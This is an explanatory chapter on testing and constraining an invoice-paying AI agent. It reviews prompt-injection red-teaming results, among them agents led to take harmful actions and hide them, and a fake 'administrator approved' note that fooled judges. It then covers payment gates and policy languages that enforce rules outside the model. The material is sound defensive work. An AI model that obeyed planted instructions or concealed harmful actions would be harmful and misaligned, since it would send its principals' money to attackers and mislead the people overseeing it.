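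The company does not always have to start over after a change. For a change that affects only some cases, Zhao and colleagues restored saved copies of the environment and reran only the cases they could not decide from the log. This led to the same decisions as live tests, with half the calls to the agent that they estimated a live test would need. The invoice agent's owner could prepare for this by saving the state of the purchasing system with each pilot case. After a change of model, the owner would have to rerun all 600 cases, and a clean result would bring the bound back to 0.5% at best. If the team had meanwhile adjusted the prompt until those 600 invoices came out right, the rerun would be much weaker evidence, and the company would need invoices that the agent's developers had never seen.

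## Attack testing

The pilot's 600 invoices came from suppliers who wanted to be paid and presumably weren't trying to mislead the agent. Suppose one in every million possible invoices would make the agent pay a stranger. Honest suppliers would hardly ever send one, so the company could run a trial for months, get a reassuring 3/n bound and never see the problem. An attacker would deliberately look for such an invoice, and could send a version, see whether money arrives, change the wording and try again.

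In attack testing, often called red teaming, people or programs play the attacker and count how often they reach their goal. The resulting attack success rate can mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of scenarios that someone breaks within a stated number of attempts. The second can be much higher than the first. If each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance of success, at least one of 500 attempts will succeed about 92% of the time.

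### How an attack could reach the invoice agent

The agent reads the invoice, the accompanying email, the delivery note, comments in the purchasing system and perhaps its own notes from earlier tasks. An outsider can put text into several of these, so a test that plants instructions only in the invoice would miss attacks through the others.

Testers usually start from what an attacker would want. For this agent, the obvious goals are to violate R1 and R5, but some attacks that would benefit an attacker break no rule at first. For example, an attacker might plant a false note in the agent's memory and profit from it a month later.

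As in a pilot, testers should record proposals and payments separately, because the first measure the model and the second measure the whole system.

### A public competition with 272,000 attempts

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week competition with a $40,000 prize pool, run by the security company Gray Swan. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios.

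Each scenario began with a conversation in which a user had made an ordinary request of an agent. The participant could insert text in one place, such as an email, a file or a web page. The agent then took one turn, during which it could use its tools several times. In one scenario, the user asked which emails were urgent, and the participant's marketing email had to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. In most scenarios, a language model also judged whether the agent's reply concealed what had happened.

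Participants broke every model, succeeding in 8,648 attempts (3.2%). Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both of which now have successors. Even a 0.5% rate did not guarantee safety in any particular scenario. Over about 12,000 attempts, participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results. They broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

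These rates count only attempts in which the agent took the harmful action and the attack also passed the test for concealment. If nobody reads the invoice agent's replies before the money leaves, a thief doesn't need concealment, so the relevant rate is how often the agent took the harmful action at all. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in about 16% of attempts, and about half of those passed the concealment test. For Opus 4.5, only about a quarter passed, which implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts.

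The rates are too high in another respect, because participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which real attackers rarely do. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn. They did not study attackers who adapt to the agent's replies over several turns. A dishonest supplier who sends invoices every week could adapt in this way and learn a good deal from which ones get paid.

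The researchers also reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A company that tests a strong model with attacks collected from weak ones will therefore measure a low attack success rate, whatever the strong model's weaknesses are. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, so attackers can sometimes reuse an existing attack.

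A buyer also cannot infer a model's resistance to attack from its general ability. The correlation between the models' attack success rates and their scores on a hard science test was weak and not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% of the time against Kimi.

### Newer models and repeated attempts

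Developers publish attack results for new models in documents called system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) includes a benchmark that Gray Swan built from 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks that had worked well across several models. The attackers' goals include unintended financial transactions, as well as data theft and destruction. Attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt against Opus 5 and 2.0% of the time with 15. The rates for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5%.

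Models from other developers did worse. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 16.5% of the time against Muse Spark, the most resistant of these models, and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Claude models ran without additional safeguards, while the others ran on their public services, which may have had some, so this difference probably didn't favor Claude.

Attacks on Opus 5 probably succeeded more often in some scenarios than in others. If every attempt had the same independent 0.2% chance of success, at least one of fifteen attempts would succeed 1 − 0.998¹⁵ ≈ 3.0% of the time, but the reported figure is 2.0%. Rounding doesn't explain the gap, because even 0.15%, the lowest rate that rounds to 0.2%, would give 2.2%.

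If all the successes came from one of the 28 scenarios, a single attack there would have to succeed 28 × 0.2% = 5.6% of the time, and at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed 58% of the time. That averages 2.1% across all 28 scenarios, close to the reported figure. Several weak scenarios of unequal difficulty could produce the same result. The gap is much wider for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose single-attempt rate of 3.1% would give 38% after 15 independent attempts, almost twice the reported 20.0%.

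When Anthropic tested Opus 5 on computer use, in which the model operates a graphical interface, the successful attacks clustered in one of 14 scenarios. Attackers made 200 attempts in each scenario, and about 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded. The success rate was about 7.5% in that one scenario and zero in the other 13.

The invoice agent is a single deployment, so the average attack success rate across a benchmark's scenarios may not describe it. Its real rate may be close to zero if it resembles the scenarios that nobody broke, but an attacker may need only a dozen or so invoices if it resembles the weak one. A reviewer should therefore ask for the results of each scenario and look first at the ones that involve payments.

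#### Zero successes in 129 browser scenarios

The technology news site The Decoder reported in *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. Attackers had ten attempts in each, and the model ran inside Claude Cowork, one of Anthropic's own products.

Attackers broke Opus 5 in none of the 129 scenarios when it ran with a set of safeguards called auto mode, which inspects incoming content for injected instructions and blocks tool calls that look dangerous. Without these safeguards, they broke it in 11 scenarios when it reasoned at length before acting, and in 15 when it did not. They broke Claude Mythos 5 in 71 scenarios without safeguards and in none with auto mode on. Much of the protection evidently came from the software around the model, so a company that connects Opus 5 to its own purchasing system can't assume it will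 get the same result without comparable safeguards.

If testers break none of 129 scenarios, up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable, by the rule of 3/n. This estimate applies only to attackers with the same skill as the testers.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

A tester can run a fixed set of attack texts against every model, which takes little effort and makes the models easy to compare. Anthropic warns that fixed sets can give a false sense of security, since a model may resist all the known patterns and still fail against a new one. An adaptive attacker studies how the target responds and rewrites the attack, as a real criminal would. Dziemian and colleagues cite work by Nasr and colleagues (2025) in which adaptive attacks easily got past defences with reported attack success rates of 0%.

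In September 2026, Anthropic published results from an enlarged Gray Swan benchmark with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The chance of breaking Opus 5 within 15 attempts was 4.8%, up from 2.0% in July. The test conditions had also changed slightly, because a filter could now pass some requests to an older model. Still, a buyer who relied on the July figure would have underestimated the rate on the newer test by more than half.

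Claude Fable 5.1 had the best result on the enlarged benchmark, with an attack success rate of 0.1% for one attempt and 1.0% within 15. Most of its failures were in computer use. Its rate for tool use, the category closest to the invoice agent, was 0.0%. The strongest model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%.

Fable 5.1's single-attempt rate comes from only five successes in 7,124 runs, so it has a large statistical uncertainty. If the runs were independent, the 95% range would be about 0.02% to 0.16%.

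Such benchmarks are also biased, because people write the attacks against the models in a competition. Those models tend to do worse on the resulting benchmark than models that nobody targeted. Anthropic therefore reports only models that were not in the competitions. This makes the comparison fairer, but it means Fable 5.1's 1.0% measures resistance to attacks written for other models. Someone who wanted to rob the invoice agent could write attacks for the model it runs on.

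The ranking was reversed in a test of coding agents that used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its interactions with models. Gray Swan trains Shade on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models and then runs it unchanged against newer ones, so it is more adaptive than a fixed set of attacks but less so than a fully adaptive attacker. Shade succeeded in 9.26% of attempts against Fable 5.1, 2.68% against Opus 5 and 0.3% against the smaller Claude Sonnet 5. A company that chose Fable 5.1 for its score on the Gray Swan benchmark would have chosen the most vulnerable of the three on this test.

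Newer models have already replaced these. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test. But in tests of coding and computer use, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated. A company would need to consider this risk separately from prompt injection, since a dishonest employee who can instruct the invoice agent directly doesn't need to hide instructions in an invoice. Fable 5.2 followed in November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so anyone who upgraded from Fable 5.1 would have had to rerun their attack tests.

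### What a success rate depends on

The table lists the main results for Opus 5, all with extended reasoning on. The probes inspect incoming content, as in auto mode, but do not block outgoing actions.

| Test of Opus 5 | Attempts per scenario | Safeguards against injection | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gray Swan benchmark, July | 15 | None | 0.2% | 2.0% on average |
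| Gray Swan benchmark, September | 15 | None | 0.4% | 4.8% on average |
| Coding, July | 200 | None | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Coding, July | 200 | Probes | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Coding, September | 200 | None | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |
| Coding, September | 200 | Probes | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Computer use, July | 200 | None | 0.54% | 1 of 14 |
| Browser, July | 10 | None | 3.70% | 11 of 129 |
| Browser, July | 10 | Auto mode | 0% | 0 of 129 |

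A vendor could truthfully say that attackers broke this model in none of the scenarios or in two thirds of them. Neither figure means much without the number of attempts, the agent's tools and safeguards, and the date of the test. Between July and September, the number of coding scenarios that attackers broke without safeguards in place rose from 13 to 27, perhaps partly because the later test included the switch to an older model, Opus 4.8, which had done much worse than Opus 5 in July.

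Results for earlier models show how much the environment, the number of attempts and safeguards can matter. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, all 200 attack attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a coding environment. In a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the chance by the 200th attempt was 57.1%.

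The choice of attacks affects the measured success rate just as much. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5% of the time in the competition, where beginners' failed experiments counted as attempts, and 2.5% of the time when the researchers reran only attacks that had worked on at least one model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that on an older Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks, the success rate was 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If those attempts had been independent, at least one of 100 would have succeeded more than 99% of the time, so successes probably clustered on this benchmark too.

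### Situations that nobody thought to test

Even a skilled attacker tests only the scenarios they are given. In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much existing safety benchmarks leave out. They studied users with honest or ambiguous requests, not attackers, but attack tests have the same problem of missing cases.

One method for finding unsafe cases that a benchmark misses has two parts. First, a language model lists the sequences of tool calls that a real user might trigger in a given environment, works out how each could go wrong, and writes test cases with different users and circumstances. Second, researchers turn the benchmark's unsafe cases into short rules for the agent, such as not sending money before confirming the recipient. They add these rules to the agent's instructions one at a time and rerun the new test cases. Any case that is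 still unsafe after the last rule is added counts as one the benchmark did not cover.

Across three benchmarks and 12 environments, the researchers conclude that over 20% of unsafe behaviours remained uncovered. Individual results ranged from about 6% to 78% and came from small or older models such as GPT-4o-mini. The uncovered share was lower for stronger models. In a banking environment, it was 6.6% for GPT-5 and 37.2% for Qwen3-32B.

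The benchmark was the same for both models, so the gap between 6.6% and 37.2% must reflect how well each model applied the rules. The measure therefore does not separate holes in the benchmark from failures by the model. It is also a share of deliberately difficult cases rather than of the cases an agent would meet in ordinary work.

Still, the individual cases are useful. In one, a user asked the agent to handle an invoice using the payment link in the same email. The agent replied to the right email but took the link from a different, forwarded one, which could have been malicious. Each step looked reasonable on its own. The same mistake in the invoice agent could send a genuine supplier's money to someone else, and a tester who only checked whether the agent obeys hidden commands would miss it. As Chen and colleagues generated more test cases, the uncovered share rose and then levelled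 off at a point that depended on the environment. A company could use a similar curve to judge when further tests of its own agent have stopped revealing new problems.

### Testing the model together with its software

A system card describes a model in the developer's test set-up, but a company runs the model inside its own scaffold, with its own tools, instructions and permissions. *AGENTS4D* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the scaffold makes a difference. It ran all 20 combinations of four scaffolds (Hermes, OpenClaw, Claude Code and Codex) and five models on the same 328 cases, 6,560 runs in total. Each case contained one planted risk, which reached the agent through the user's message, an uploaded file, a web page, an add-on skill, stored memory or a tool.

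The agents behaved unsafely in 68.0% of runs. In 66.2% of all runs, they behaved unsafely and completed the task, so a pilot that counted completed tasks would have recorded those runs as successes.

OpenClaw was the safest scaffold with three of the models, and Hermes was safest with the other two, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A company therefore can't assume that the safest scaffold for one model will be the safest for another. Qwen3.7-Plus, by contrast, had the lowest unsafe rate of any model in all four scaffolds, ranging from 58% to 64%. These rates count only runs in which the agent demonstrably encountered the planted risk or behaved unsafely.

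How the risk reached the agent made a larger difference. When the planted text was hidden in otherwise normal content, agents behaved unsafely in 99% of runs if it came in an add-on skill and in 47% if it came through a tool. A company that tested the invoice agent only with instructions in PDFs would learn little about how the agent responds to the same instructions when they arrive through its memory or an add-on.

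The 68% is not comparable with the 0.2% for Opus 5. Zhou and colleagues tested different models on different tasks, and they counted prohibited attempts as unsafe even if no harm followed, whereas the invoice agent's boundary is violated only when an action is executed. They added no defences, and software answered permission prompts that a person might have refused. However, their attacker used one fixed text per case and could not adapt, so a determined attacker might have done better. Each combination ran each case only once. The study is most useful for comparing set-ups, because they all faced the same cases.

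### Whether the model can be trusted to resist

One view is that model resistance is becoming good enough for many uses. It has certainly improved fast. In the browser test without safeguards, attackers succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 81 of 129 scenarios and against Opus 5 in 11. Real attackers know less about their target than the testers do, and every failed attempt increases the chance that somebody notices. A company can also cap payments to limit what a successful attack is worth. With a cap of €5,000, an attempt with a 0.2% chance of success is worth at most €10 to the thief on average. Companies already accept some losses from people who deceive human clerks.

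The other view is that companies should design the system assuming that somebody will eventually fool the model. The Decoder reports that OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise putting containment ahead of efficiency. Dziemian and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government AI institutes, call for designs that restrict what an agent can do and prevent untrusted text from steering it. They note that even a low attack success rate is a meaningful risk for agents that process thousands of outside inputs a day.

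The €10 calculation also assumes that each attempt starts afresh, but an attacker can reuse whatever works. When the researchers reran successful attacks against the same Claude and GPT models, the attacks worked again at least half of the time. At a success rate of 0.2% per attempt, a thief might need about 500 invoices to find one that works, but each later copy of it could have an even chance of bringing in another €5,000. The thief could also send the same text to other companies whose agents run on the same model. The average loss per attempt is therefore a poor guide to what happens after the first success.

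For the invoice agent, the second view is the safer basis for R1 to R4, because the company can enforce those rules without relying on the model. R5 needs judgement, so its defence still includes a model that is hard to fool, along with the people who count the boxes.

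## Limits enforced outside the model

A gate is a program that stands between the agent and the bank. The invoice agent has no bank password, so it sends the gate a request with an account number, an amount and an invoice number. The gate forwards the request to the bank only if it passes every check against the boundary. Suppose a hidden line in an invoice gets the model to request a payment to a stranger. The gate doesn't find the stranger's account number on the payee list, so no money moves. The company can therefore argue, without claiming anything about the model, that the agent will never break R1. That argument depends on the gate's code, the data the gate reads, and the agent having no other way to pay.

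Attack tests can't establish this. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, Anderson (1972) discussed the "tiger teams" that tried to break into computer systems. Other flaws might remain after engineers fixed the ones a team found, and if a team found none, the state of the system's security was still unknown.

### Three requirements for a gate

Anderson's report dealt with computers that many people shared. The threat was a user with legitimate access who writes a program to reach other people's data. An agent that reads outside documents is in a similar position, because its access is real and a stranger may be steering it. The report proposed checking every use a program makes of data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do. The checking mechanism has to meet three requirements, which apply to a payment gate as follows:

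- It must always run. The bank should accept payment requests only from the gate, and the agent should hold no credential that works without it.
- It must be tamper-proof. The agent must be unable to change the gate's code, its limits, the payee list or the running totals.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Anderson's example of a failure was an operating system with 200,000 to 300,000 instructions.

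A gate for R1 to R4 might take a page or two of code. An auditor can read all of it, and a tester can try the cases where mistakes usually occur, such as a payment of €5,000.01 or a payee removed a minute ago.

Anderson added that any program exempt from the checks becomes part of the security mechanism and must be tamper-proof and small. If the company's old treasury software can pay suppliers without going through the gate, and the agent can send it instructions, a reviewer has to examine the treasury software too.

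### Which rules a gate can enforce

In the classic paper *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied monitors that follow a program step by step and stop it just before it breaks a rule. Such a monitor has a record of what the program has done, but no information about what it will do. Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules of the form "this never happens". Any breach of such a rule shows in a finite record. In one of his examples, a monitor can prevent a seller whose customer has paid from doing anything except deliver the service. It can't guarantee delivery, because the seller may stop.

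Even some safety properties are beyond what a monitor can enforce, because it can only block actions. "No valid invoice waits longer than 30 days" is a safety property, since a breach is clear on day 31. The gate can block a wrong payment, but it can't stop time from passing or make the agent pay on time.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends this theory to agents whose actions are irreversible. In Ray's model, an action has a type and some data, such as "pay" with an account and an amount. The record contains only the actions that have taken effect, and a policy defines which records the company accepts. For each proposed action, the gate receives the record so far and the answers to a fixed set of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the account is on the payee list. It then allows the action, blocks it or substitutes another.

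Ray sets two conditions for a good gate. A gate is sound if the record never contains a breach of the policy, whatever the agent proposes. It is transparent if it changes nothing as long as the agent's proposals comply with the policy. A gate needs to meet both conditions, because it could be sound simply by blocking every payment, or transparent simply by allowing them all.

The main theorem is that a gate can be both sound and transparent if and only if the policy is a safety property and the gate's memory is sufficient to tell whether the record so far is clean. The theorem assumes that the answers to the yes-or-no questions are correct.

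In the first half of the proof, the policy is a safety property, and the gate keeps track of the record and refuses any action that would complete a breach. In the second half, the policy is not a safety property, so there is some forbidden sequence of actions that could still continue acceptably at every point. If the agent proposes that sequence one action at a time, a transparent gate must allow each action, because a compliant agent might have started the same way. The gate therefore allows the entire forbidden sequence, so it isn't sound.

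The gate can enforce a daily cap because the breach happens when a specific payment takes the total over the limit, and the gate needs to store only one running total per payee per day. It can also enforce revocation, since it needs only to check whether the company has withdrawn the agent's access.

The gate can't enforce the rule "every payment is eventually confirmed". An unconfirmed payment doesn't breach the rule, because the confirmation may still arrive. The gate therefore has to allow the payment, and it can't take the money back if no confirmation comes. In older theory, a monitor could hold an action in a buffer until the matching action arrived, but that doesn't help if the supplier confirms receipt only after it has the money. The company could instead enforce a related rule, such as "make no payment to a supplier while an earlier one is unconfirmed". That would leave at most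 one unconfirmed payment per supplier, but it would delay some legitimate payments.

Ray also considers whether software can check the rules themselves, for example by working out whether a rule could ever refuse anything. Software can do this for a class of simple rules that includes caps and revocation. No program can do it in every case if the rule language has two counters that can be increased, decreased and tested for zero. This is a good reason to write payment rules in a limited language.

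#### When a fallible judge supplies the answer

To help enforce R5, the company could ask a second language model to score each invoice for signs of fraud and have the gate block those above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more fraud but also blocks more honest suppliers. Ray uses a standard result from statistics to show that, for a given amount of information, each rate of missed violations has a minimum rate of false blocks. Combining several rules or judges that use the same information can't lower this minimum, but better information can, such as a delivery scan that the supplier can't forge.

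Setting a judge to miss few attacks can make it block most legitimate instructions. Ray had 23 judges score 132 instructions, 97 legitimate and 35 from attackers. With the threshold set to miss at most 10% of attacks, Gemma-2-9B, an older open model, missed 1% and blocked 78% of the legitimate instructions. With a 5% target, the method blocked every instruction, whichever judge it used, because it set each threshold on half of the 35 attacks, which is too few to certify a 5% miss rate even for a judge that catches them all. Attackers can also target the judge. When Ray added a short note claiming that an administrator had already approved the request, the miss rates of eight of 11 judges rose by 20 to 60 percentage points.

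Ray then ran a small agent with such a gate for 949 episodes in each set-up. A strict gate cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A lenient gate blocked 12% of calls, and successful attacks fell to 30, which was not a statistically significant reduction.

Blocking can also change what an agent does next. In a separate comparison on 389 tasks, the lenient gate stopped 29 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 22 others succeeded only when it was on. Ray takes this as evidence that the agent changes course after a refusal, though some of the difference may be ordinary variation between runs. A company assessing a fallible judge should therefore test it while it is blocking.

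### R1 to R5 at the gate

| Rule | What the gate needs | What it can guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R1, approved payees | The current list of bank accounts | No payment to an account outside the list |
| R2, €5,000 per payment | The amount, in euros | No larger payment |
| R3, €20,000 per payee and day | A running total and a reliable clock | No payment that takes the total over the cap |
| R4, no payment after revocation | The status of the agent's access at the moment of release | No new payment, though one may already be with the bank |
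| R5, genuine invoices for goods received | Facts that no database fully records | Only the parts that other records can settle |

R5 has the form of a safety property, because paying a forged invoice is a breach as soon as the money leaves. The gate can't observe the forgery, but the company can still turn parts of R5 into exact checks. The gate might require an order with the same number, an amount no higher than the order's, a delivery that warehouse staff have recorded and an invoice number that the company has not already paid. The check on the amount would catch many of the overpayments that stay under R2's cap. A false entry by someone in the warehouse would still get through.

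The gate could check R3 like this:

```
total[account, day] starts at 0

check_R3(account, amount):
    day = today's date on the gate's own clock
    lock total[account, day]
        if amount <= 0 or total[account, day] + amount > 20000:
            answer = REFUSE
        else:
            total[account, day] = total[account, day] + amount
            answer = ALLOW
    unlock total[account, day]
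    return answer
```

Suppose a supplier has already received €12,000 today, and the agent requests three more payments.

| Request | Total before | Total if paid | Answer | Total after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| €4,500 | €12,000 | €16,500 | Allow | €16,500 |
| €4,000 | €16,500 | €20,500 | Refuse | €16,500 |
| €3,500 | €16,500 | €20,000 | Allow | €20,000 |

A refused request leaves the total unchanged, so a smaller payment can still go out. The gate refuses amounts of zero or less because a request for minus €10,000 would otherwise lower the total and make room for another €10,000. The gate adds each approved amount to the total before it contacts the bank. If the bank then rejects the payment, the total stays too high until someone corrects it, which may block a legitimate payment but can't let payments exceed the limit.

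The code enforces R3 exactly as the company wrote it, so a supplier could receive €20,000 just before midnight and another €20,000 just after. A company that wants to prevent this can cap the total over any 24 hours, which a gate can also enforce if it stores the time of each payment.

### Policy languages for tool calls

Writing each check by hand is manageable for four rules, but an agent with 40 tools needs something more general. Several research groups have designed small languages for such rules. A rule in AgentSpec, by Wang, Poskitt and Sun, consists of a trigger, a condition and the action to take when the condition holds. A language model can write the rules, but not reliably. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) cites AgentSpec's own figures of 95.56% precision and 70.96% recall for generated rules that govern robots and similar agents. The rules seldom raised a false alarm but missed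 nearly three in ten of the cases they should have caught.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the rules change with the task. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, and the gate blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A separate program, called a solver, then checks whether each change would permit anything new. A change that only removes permissions takes effect at once, but one that adds any needs approval. A hidden instruction might fool the model into proposing a new permission, but that permission would still need approval. This protects the company only if whoever approves the change looks carefully, and Progent can also run with automatic approval.

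Shi and colleagues report that Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the material an agent reads. About 6% of rule changes needed approval. If the invoice agent needed one change per invoice, that rate would mean about 60 approvals a day.

Yu and colleagues reran Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks with a different model, and 5.6% of attacks still succeeded. Most of these came from two tasks in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill without giving the account number. Rules based on the user's request couldn't specify the right account, so they allowed payment to the attacker's. The invoice agent has the same problem every day, so R1 relies on a list that people maintain.

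Yu and colleagues' own system, NOMOS, uses a language model once to translate the company's written policy into rules. Ordinary software checks the translation, and no model takes part in decisions after that. For the banking tasks, NOMOS produced three rules, one of which allows payments only to accounts that the user named or that appear in past transactions. The gate takes its facts from tool results and the user's own words, never from the agent's claims, so an agent's statement that "the user has approved this" does not affect the decision.

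In 122 of 288 attack trials, the agent tried to pay the attacker's account or otherwise carry out the attacker's request, and the gate blocked it every time. The agent completed 70.8% of ordinary tasks with the gate and 79.2% without it, though with only 16 different tasks, that difference could be due to chance. One cause of the drop was that the gate blocked payment of a bill, even when it was genuine, because the account number appeared only in the bill itself.

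| Design | Measured by | Attack success rate, without and with the defence | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Progent, all of AgentDojo | Shi and colleagues | 39.9% and 1.0% | 79.4% and 76.3% |
| Progent, banking tasks | Yu and colleagues | 46.5% and 5.6% | 79.2% and 62.5% |
| NOMOS, banking tasks | Yu and colleagues | 46.5% and 0.0% | 79.2% and 70.8% |

NOMOS's 0.0% means that the attacker received nothing, but some unwanted payments still went out. In eight of the 288 trials, the agent responded to a planted instruction by paying someone already in the transaction history, which the rule allows. With a second model, Llama-3.3-70B, this happened in 11 of 140 trials and moved $41,250, including four payments of $10,000 during a task in which the user had only asked a question. R2 would have blocked payments of that size, but four payments of €5,000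 to an approved supplier would pass R1 to R4.

Gates don't always reduce the number of completed tasks. In simulated airline customer service, Yu and colleagues found that 66.3% of the unprotected agent's changes to bookings and accounts broke a rule, under a strict reading of the rules that requires a new confirmation from the customer for each change. With the gate on, 2.6% did. The agent completed 47.6% of tasks on a single run, up from 39.2%, probably because a refusal that names the broken rule lets it look for a permitted way to finish. That gain was not statistically significant, but the gains in tasks completed on two, three and four runs in a row were. The gate took a few millionths of a second per decision. Using a language model to review every change instead worked about as well but made the runs 74% longer.

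#### Defects in the rules

A gate enforces a badly written rule as strictly as a good one. When Yu and colleagues turned off their checks on the translated rules, eight of 14 airline rules and three of five retail rules could not work. One retail rule required customers to identify themselves before the agent used any tool, including the tools that identify customers, so the agent could never have used any tool.

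Someone would notice that mistake within minutes, but a rule that never blocks anything is harder to detect. In a set of workplace messaging tasks, one rule checked for a recipient in a field that some tools didn't have, so it never applied to those tools, and attacks succeeded in 15 of 105 trials. After the rule was repaired, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 14.3% of ordinary tasks, down from 57.1%. Many of those tasks required the agent to write to people or places it had found by reading, and the repaired rule allowed only recipients the user had named.

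Yu and colleagues also replay new rules against logs of an agent that ran without them. In a telecoms example, the policy said to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The translation reversed this and banned payment requests for overdue bills. In the replay, the rule would have refused 47 of 49 requests in conversations that had ended well. The owner of the invoice agent could likewise run the pilot's 600 payments through the gate before going live.

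### Keeping supplier text away from the plan

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) changes the agent itself. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes it as using one language model that makes the plan and never receives any tool output, and a second, quarantined model that reads that output but makes no decisions.

In the invoice agent, the planner would work only from the company's instructions. Its plan might be to read the amount on the invoice, look up the supplier's account in the payee list and request the payment. The second model would read the invoice and return the amount. If the invoice contained an instruction to pay a new account, only the second model would read it, and that model couldn't add a step to the plan.

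CaMeL also tracks where each piece of data came from. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes a software layer that checks each tool call against the origin of its data, whichever model is in use. A rule could then require an account number to come from the payee list and never from an invoice. The amount still has to come from the invoice, so a supplier who writes €4,900 instead of €490 can mislead the agent. R2, R3 and a comparison with the order remain necessary.

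According to Yu and colleagues, CaMeL reduced successful attacks to zero with some models. In its best-known configuration, the agent completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% without CaMeL, and across six configurations the loss ranged from 3 to 32 percentage points. Fixed plans suit routine work such as paying invoices better than open-ended requests, where the agent has to read something before it can tell what to do next. *Operationalizing CaMeL* points out another weakness in CaMeL, which writes its plans in a restricted form of Python. Some features inherited from Python make it hard to prove in advance where data will flow.

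### Authority checks for finance

A payment that is within the rules when someone approves it may break them a minute later, for example because the company has revoked the agent's access or another payment has used up the supplier's daily limit. *Context Is Not Authority* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with SAGE-Fin, a design for agents in financial markets and customer service.

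SAGE-Fin turns a proposal into a structured record of the agent's intended action and the evidence it requires. Missing or outdated evidence reduces what the agent may do or blocks the action. If the evidence is sufficient, trusted software issues a receipt that permits only that action, on that account, within a time limit. The software that carries out the action rechecks the receipt against current information just before acting. A signed mandate could be part of the required evidence.

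For the invoice agent, a receipt for €4,200 to one supplier could not authorise €4,300, or the same amount to another supplier, and it would lapse if the company revoked the agent's access before the payment. Different steps also have different types of receipt. A reservation shows that money is available but doesn't permit spending it. In one demonstration, a proposed share purchase had a valid reservation, but the final check refused it because the evidence was stale and the risk controls were missing.

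Tang and colleagues tested the design on 616 cases. The full version approved none of the 587 cases that the full rules forbid, compared with 61 for a version that checked only when it issued the receipt. The researchers wrote the cases and expected answers together with the rules, so the results show that the software follows its specification but are weak evidence of safety in use. The tests did not involve a language model or measure how many tasks an agent would complete. A digital-asset platform has used the part that controls replies to customers, and the platform's reviewers liked it, but there are no published figures. The part that would control payments and trades is still a prototype.

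### A guarantee that survives a change of model

A company that replaces the agent's model loses most of what it learned from the pilot and the attack tests, but it keeps the guarantee for R1 to R4 because the gate's soundness doesn't depend on what the agent proposes or why. With a worse model, the gate may refuse more requests.

In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates*, Baheri and Wei (2026) try to extend this advantage to actions that cause harm only some of the time. Engineers choose a few yes-or-no facts that describe the situation, such as whether the agent can write to protected files. The method then uses logs to estimate how often each action leads from one situation to another. Allowing for error in those estimates, it calculates the highest chance of irreversible harm that any agent could cause within a set number of permitted actions. If that chance is too high, the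 method removes permissions until the chance is acceptable.

In a simulated file system, seven agents, one scripted and six running on three open language models, completed 1,050 episodes behind such a filter with no unsafe outcome. That record alone would bound the rate of unsafe outcomes at about 0.3%. The stronger claim, that a new model needs no new calculation, comes from the mathematics, which assumes that the chosen facts capture everything about the past that affects what happens next, that engineers have listed every result an action could have, and that the surroundings react in the same way to every model. A fraudster who tailors forged documents to the model in use could violate the last assumption, so the method seems safer for file systems than for invoices from strangers.

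### Where the guarantee breaks

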